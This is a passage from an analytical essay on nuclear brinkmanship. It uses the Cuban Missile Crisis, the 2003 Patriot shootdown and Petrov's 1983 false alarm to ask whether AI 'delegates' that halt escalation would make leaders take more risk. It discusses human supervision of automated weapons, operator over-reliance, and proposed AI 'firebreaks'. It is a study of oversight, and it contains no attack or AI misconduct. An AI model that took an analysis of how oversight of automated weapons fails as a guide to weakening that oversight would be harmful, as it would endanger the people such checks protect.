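The navy's handling of the blockade is a less certain example. Kennedy's advisers wanted the ring of ships closer to Cuba, to give Moscow more time to think, and wanted the navy to cripple defiant ships rather than sink them. Dixit and colleagues, following the political scientist Graham Allison, say the navy mostly kept to its standard procedures despite McNamara's explicit instructions. This seems to conflict with the U.S. Naval Institute's account, in which Kennedy controlled every boarding. Both could be true if Kennedy chose which ships to stop while the navy decided how to carry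 out the rest of the operation.

Dixit and colleagues also describe the navy as fairly gentle with merchant ships. It let a tanker through without boarding it and gave the freighter *Marucla* only a cursory inspection. On 26 October Khrushchev privately offered to remove the missiles in return for a promise not to invade Cuba. He then asked the United States to remove its missiles from Turkey as well. Dixit and colleagues think that conciliatory articles in American newspapers and the navy's restraint had emboldened him.

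This is the closest thing in October 1962 to a leader pressing harder because the other side's forces held back. But the evidence for his motive is indirect. He also asked for more rather than taking a new military risk, and he gave way two days later.

Subordinates have exceeded their orders in many other conflicts. Pauly and McDermott mention Indian commanders who provoked skirmishes in Kashmir without approval from Delhi, and Sir Arthur Harris, who commanded British bombers in the Second World War. In September 1944, Harris's superior told him to concentrate on oil and transport targets in Germany, but only 6 per cent of the bombs his force dropped the next month fell on oil targets. These examples show that the problem is common, but its rate is unknown because nobody has counted the officers who stopped where their leaders wanted.

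### What the junior staff had not seen

Participants in the crisis disagreed greatly about the danger. The table combines estimates reported by Ellsberg, by Dixit and colleagues, and by Hellman (2022) in *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis*.

| Source of the estimate | Chance of war |
|---|---|
| Ellsberg and his immediate superiors | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser | 1 in 100 |
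| Paul Nitze, a senior Pentagon official | 1 in 10 |
| Kennedy, on the day the blockade began | 1 in 5 |
| Kennedy, as his speechwriter later quoted him | Between 1 in 3 and 1 in 2 |

Kennedy's lower figure is 20 to 200 times the working-level estimate. Ellsberg's group had counted on Khrushchev being rational enough to back down against a stronger opponent, and had not seen how far the leaders were losing control of their own forces. According to Dixit and colleagues, the higher estimates astounded Ellsberg at the time, but he later decided they were correct.

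Rank does not explain the whole difference. Bundy and the treasury secretary, Douglas Dillon, were both in Kennedy's inner circle, and Dillon said that "we didn't think there was any real risk of a nuclear exchange". Hellman warns that participants sometimes had reasons to play down the danger and sometimes to exaggerate it. Kennedy didn't know about the nuclear torpedoes either, so better information about B-59 doesn't explain why his estimate was high.

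Ellsberg eventually put the risk on 27 October above Nitze's estimate of one in ten. In a passage from his 2017 book, reproduced in Milan's *Ellsberg on the Cuban Missile Crisis*, he wrote that the reasons had remained unknown to Americans for thirty and in some cases forty years. Hellman also puts the chance of a crisis like this one ending in full-scale nuclear war above 10 per cent. The crisis happened only once, so no one can check these estimates against an observed frequency.

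The estimates differ enough to change what a leader should do. In the one-leader model, a leader who regards catastrophe as 1,000 times as bad as victory is good has a resolve of 0.2 per cent. That leader would stand firm at a risk of 1 in 1,000 but yield long before the risk reached 1 in 5.

Kennedy did not yield at a 1 in 5 risk of catastrophe. If the model described him exactly, and losing was as bad as winning was good, he must have thought catastrophe was at most nine times as bad as losing, which is hard to believe. The war he had in mind may have been smaller than an all-out nuclear one. He also thought that giving way would be dangerous, since the Soviets could use the missiles to force the Western powers out of Berlin. Or, as Ellsberg came to think, he may have expected to be able to stop later.

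Like Ellsberg's working group, officials who tested an AI delegate before a crisis might know their own system well and still have little idea what a tired officer on the other side would do.

The world's survival of October 1962 is weak evidence that the officers were reliable. Suppose the crisis produced five incidents that could have led to nuclear war, and people halted all of them. If they had only a 55 per cent chance of halting each one, they would still halt all five in about one in 20 such crises. Five successes therefore rule out only very poor reliability. The evidence is also biased towards success, because a nuclear war would have left fewer people to study the crisis.

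### Leaders as a source of chance

Pauly and McDermott argue that the danger of accidents comes from how leaders respond to them. They replace Schelling's cliff with a series of ledges. An accident may drop both climbers to a lower ledge, but someone must then choose whether to jump again or climb back up.

Anger and fear affect that choice differently. Anger makes people more willing to take risks and more confident of winning, while fear makes them more pessimistic and cautious. Khrushchev's alarm over the U-2 fits the pattern for fear. The Soviet ambassador gave Henry Kissinger an example of anger during the 1973 Middle East war, when he warned that leaders in Moscow had "become so angry, they want troops". A delegate that halts incidents would prevent some of the events that provoke anger, but it would also remove some of the fear that makes leaders stop.

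Pauly and McDermott expect leaders who overrate their control of events to discount the risk of accidents, and add that politics selects for confident people. They also note that each side may be convinced that it is rational while suspecting that the other might escalate without good reason. Leaders who are this sure of their own control and rationality can easily believe that they will stop in time.

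In 1969, Richard Nixon tried to make North Vietnam and its Soviet allies believe that nobody could restrain him. He told Kissinger to say that the president was "out of control", and eighteen B-52s carrying thermonuclear weapons flew towards Soviet airspace. The attempt failed, and a North Vietnamese official later explained that American troops were already leaving, so the threat was shrinking. The Soviet ambassador took Nixon's behaviour as a sign of weakness.

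Meanwhile the operation created a danger that Nixon had not planned. Two of the bombers flew so close together that a later Air Force report called the operation unsafe. Nixon's rivals wrongly thought he was in full control and were not frightened, so he had added to the risk without gaining any bargaining power.

Pauly and McDermott's examples illustrate their theory but do not prove that emotion decides nuclear crises. Some of the leaders in them lashed out and others recoiled. Nobody can yet predict which a particular leader will do, so leaders' confidence in their own restraint is poor evidence that they will show it.

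### Automated weapons and false warnings

People have also supervised automated weapons that could kill people by misidentifying a target. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. The system had classified the jet as a missile homing in on radar, and its operators did not override it in the minute or so they had.

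The British military inquiry found that the battery had electronically asked the aircraft to identify itself and received no reply. The battery also had no link to the wider picture of the air war, and the crew's training had not concentrated on spotting false alarms. This left the operators with little independent evidence to check the machine's output against, so they could easily repeat its errors. They also thought they were under attack, which made waiting seem dangerous.

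A human check had worked twenty years earlier, in 1983, when the Soviet early-warning satellite system, Oko, reported an American missile attack and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report false. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) credits him with preventing a nuclear catastrophe. That may overstate his role, since his superiors would still have had to decide to launch, but he kept the false alarm from reaching them as a warning of a real attack.

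Two incidents can't show how often operators catch a machine's mistakes. The Federation of American Scientists expects the rate to vary with circumstances. Operators defer to automated systems most when they are short of time and overloaded with information, while those who have seen a system fail may ignore it when it is right. Operators' skills also fade as they come to rely on a system. A leader who keeps a human supervisor over an AI delegate therefore can't multiply their two failure rates to estimate how often both will fail.

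### What a delegate cannot halt

A delegate can refuse to take the next step only for its own side, and it can respond only to what it has detected. Early in the blockade, Kennedy asked whether there was some way to avoid a first clash with a Soviet submarine, according to a memoir by his brother Robert that Arkhipov quoted. Kennedy could have ordered his ships to keep their distance, but he had no power over Savitsky and did not know about the nuclear torpedo. Neither leader could control Fidel Castro, who ordered Cuban gunners to fire on American planes and refused a Soviet request to withdraw the order.

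Suppose, for illustration, that each side causes half of all incidents, and that a delegate detects 90 per cent of the incidents its own side causes and halts 95 per cent of those it detects.

| Arrangement | Share of all incidents halted |
|---|---|
| One side has a delegate | 43% |
| Both sides have one | 86% |
| Both sides have one, but third parties cause a fifth of incidents | 68% |

A leader who had seen the delegate pass 95 per cent of its tests might assume it would stop 95 per cent of incidents from becoming catastrophes. In the one-leader model, this leader would stand firm even if an incident were certain, expecting a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe. If the rival had no delegate and nobody else intervened, the real chance would be 57 per cent. The tests would have been accurate, but only for incidents the delegate could see and control.

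A delegate can sometimes overcome this limit by persuading the other side to stop, as the American destroyer captain may have done with his apology, or by turning away to give it room. Both depend on how the rival reacts. Savitsky had to believe the signal, and Khrushchev had to treat the bombers on his radar as less than an attack.

### Military AI in late 2026

Armed forces now use AI in several of the tasks that mattered in 1962. The Federation of American Scientists describes systems that recommend targets and help set the timing of strikes. AI-supported analysis can also influence where forces move and how governments read warnings of an attack. Kimball (2026) writes in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that the United States, China and Russia are racing to add AI tools to their conventional forces and their nuclear command systems. The three countries want to process more information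 faster, which the Pentagon calls gaining a "decision advantage".

In most of these uses, AI is closer to an adviser than to a delegate that chooses its own moves, but that distinction may not hold for long in a crisis. Kimball worries that commanders under pressure will pick from a menu of options given to them by a machine. The Federation of American Scientists thinks the most important way current AI affects stability is by reducing the time available, since officials in a hurry check less and consult fewer people. On Plokhy's account, the apology to B-59 helped because someone had a few moments to notice it.

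It is also unsettled who controls an AI delegate's limits. In February 2026, the AI company Anthropic and the US Department of Defense disagreed over the company's rules for military use of its models. A supplier may therefore help set the point at which a delegate stops, and a government that dislikes that point can try to change the terms or find another supplier. Rivals trying to predict the delegate's behaviour would have to guess the outcome.

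Nuclear-armed states have said more about nuclear launches than about the steps that lead to them. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France declared they would keep people in control of decisions about using nuclear weapons, and in 2024 the American and Chinese presidents jointly affirmed the same principle. Kimball describes a growing international consensus that machines must never replace human judgement in authorising or carrying out a launch. But governments have not agreed on what human control means or how to verify it, and Kimball says they have not held sustained talks on putting it into practice.

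Even a well-defined promise of this kind would not cover lesser steps, such as blockades and conventional strikes, that also raise the shared risk. Kimball says that conventional attacks on infrastructure connected with nuclear weapons could provoke nuclear retaliation, and that India made such an attack in its 2025 war with Pakistan. And a person could have intervened in 2003, when the Patriot battery fired on the Tornado.

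Kimball suggests that governments hold technical talks on automated "firebreaks", which would block AI-enabled actions that lead towards nuclear escalation. The firebreaks would give machines a stopping point, so the gain in safety would again depend on whether leaders pressed harder in a crisis because of them.

None of these sources quotes an official or leader who relies on AI to contain escalation. Militaries' public statements about speed and information help explain why they want AI, but don't show how much danger their leaders would accept once they had it. The claim that leaders would press harder therefore rests on models, experiments with other people, and analogies such as October 1962. Public statements may never settle the question, because a leader who wants a rival to be afraid has good reason not to announce that a machine will stop in time.
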